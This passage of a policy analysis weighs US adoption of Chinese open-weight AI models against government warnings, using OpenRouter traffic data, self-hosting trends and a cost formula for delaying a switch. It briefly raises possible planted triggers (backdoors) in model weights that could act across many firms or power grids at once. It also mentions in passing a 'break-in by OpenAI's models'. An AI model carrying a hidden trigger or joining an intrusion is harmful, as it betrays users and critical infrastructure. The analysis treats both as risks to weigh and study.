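The House chairmen wrote in April 2026 that the Chinese share of "global AI workloads" had reportedly grown from 1% in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. The figures resemble those in a December 2025 study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, but it covered only OpenRouter's traffic. In that study, Chinese open models reached nearly 30% of traffic in some weeks and averaged about 13% over the year. By the week ending November 22, 2026, leading Chinese models had about 53% of OpenRouter's traffic.

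Adoption therefore grew over the period of the state bans, the 2025 House report, CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, and the tests by CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Hirundo. *The ATOM Report* also found that total downloads of Chinese models passed those of American models in summer 2025, a few months after most of the government bans in the table. The warnings did not reverse the growth, but these figures cannot show whether the warnings slowed it.

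Too much else changed at the same time to isolate the effect of the warnings. Chinese developers released better models, and agents came to dominate OpenRouter's traffic, which made a low price per token more valuable. TelecomLive's *China’s open-source dominance threatens US AI lead, US advisory body warns* describes a report in which a congressional advisory body said lower cost was driving the worldwide use of Chinese models. Without the warnings, the Chinese share might have reached 53% sooner or gone higher.

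A better estimate would compare Chinese models with similar open models from other countries:

effect of a warning = (growth of Chinese models after − before) − (growth of comparable models after − before)

The calculation should use growth in volume rather than market share. Shares add up to 100%, so a fall in the Chinese share would automatically raise the others and make the effect look too large. Even then, a new Qwen release in the same month could hide the effect of a warning. Cohere's post and the House report are too recent for this test, because a company may take months to replace a model.

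Nobody seems to have published a survey of the same companies' views on Chinese models before and after a major warning, so the closest substitute is data from security vendors. In January 2025, Netskope, which controls companies' access to websites, told Bloomberg that about 52% of its customers were blocking DeepSeek's site completely. These customers were probably more cautious than the average company, since they had already bought a product for blocking websites. Some may also have used DeepSeek's weights elsewhere while blocking the hosted service.

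Some evidence points to such a shift. SemiAnalysis reported in July 2025 that DeepSeek's own service was losing traffic share, while use of its R1 and V3 models on other companies' servers had grown nearly twentyfold since R1's release. Airbnb and DoorDash also use Chinese models without paying the developers. One would expect this pattern if buyers had taken the data warnings seriously and concluded that self-run weights were safe enough.

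However, SemiAnalysis attributed DeepSeek's loss mainly to its slow service, which it linked to a shortage of computing power. Price, speed and the freedom to customise a model would favour other hosts even without the warnings. The warnings probably encouraged some companies to avoid Chinese servers, but the published data can't separate their effect from the convenience of running the model elsewhere.

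The shift to self-run weights keeps users' prompts away from DeepSeek, which was the aim of most of the bans, but it doesn't address censorship in the weights, worse code for some customers or a possible planted trigger. If the warnings did cause this shift, they helped companies avoid the risk with the best evidence but not the risks that researchers understand least.

### The cost of acting early and the cost of waiting

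A company that avoids Chinese models today gives up some highly ranked ones. In the most recent independent ranking that the House committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, according to Bot Mutiny. Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese industry experts warned the inquiry would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The Chinese state owns Global Times, but the American chairmen shared a similar concern, that companies would have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

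A broad ban on Chinese models could also hurt defenders. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models, which it could not have done under such a ban. American developers and Cohere would gain customers from a ban whether or not it made anyone safer, which is a good reason not to let companies that sell competing models decide what evidence is enough to justify one.

Waiting has its own cost if the suspicion later proves right, or if Congress bans the models without proof. Let *S* be the yearly saving from a Chinese model, *n* the number of years before a forced removal might come, *q* the chance that it comes, *R* the cost of the removal, and *H* the expected harm in the meantime. Waiting is cheaper if

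*n* × *S* > *q* × *R* + *H*

Suppose, using invented numbers, a company saves $200,000 a year for three years, would have to spend $1 million to remove the model, and expects $100,000 of harm. Waiting is then cheaper as long as the chance of a forced removal is below 50%. The result depends heavily on *R*. If removal cost only $100,000, waiting would be cheaper even if removal were certain.

The chairmen compare Chinese AI with Huawei's equipment and Chinese drones made by DJI. They are right that a renamed model is harder to find than a radio on a tower, but it can be much easier to replace once found. *R* is close to zero for most of DoorDash's uses. It is higher for the model that would take six months to replace, and probably higher still for Anysphere, which built a product on Kimi. Any company can reduce *R* by keeping its tests and data separate from the model, so that it can try a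 replacement quickly.

Individual companies may still underestimate the danger. Mark Montgomery of the think tank FDD told Smalley that businesses will ignore security in pursuit of a lower initial cost. A company choosing a model also would not account for the risk to others. If thousands of companies run the same weights, one working trigger could affect them all at once, and a power failure would harm people who had no say in the choice of model. Governments therefore have a reason to set stricter rules for power grids than a power company would set for itself.

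Depending on Chinese models can be risky even if they contain no backdoor. The chairmen report that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. A company could keep using the weights it had already downloaded, as IANS notes, but might lose access to better versions. An American, French or Canadian alternative would reduce that risk.

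The committees' proposed ban is narrower than their warnings. It would apply to federal systems and contract work, and to high-risk infrastructure. Airbnb could still use Qwen to summarise customer calls, and DoorDash could keep its 25 model families, as long as neither used them for government work.
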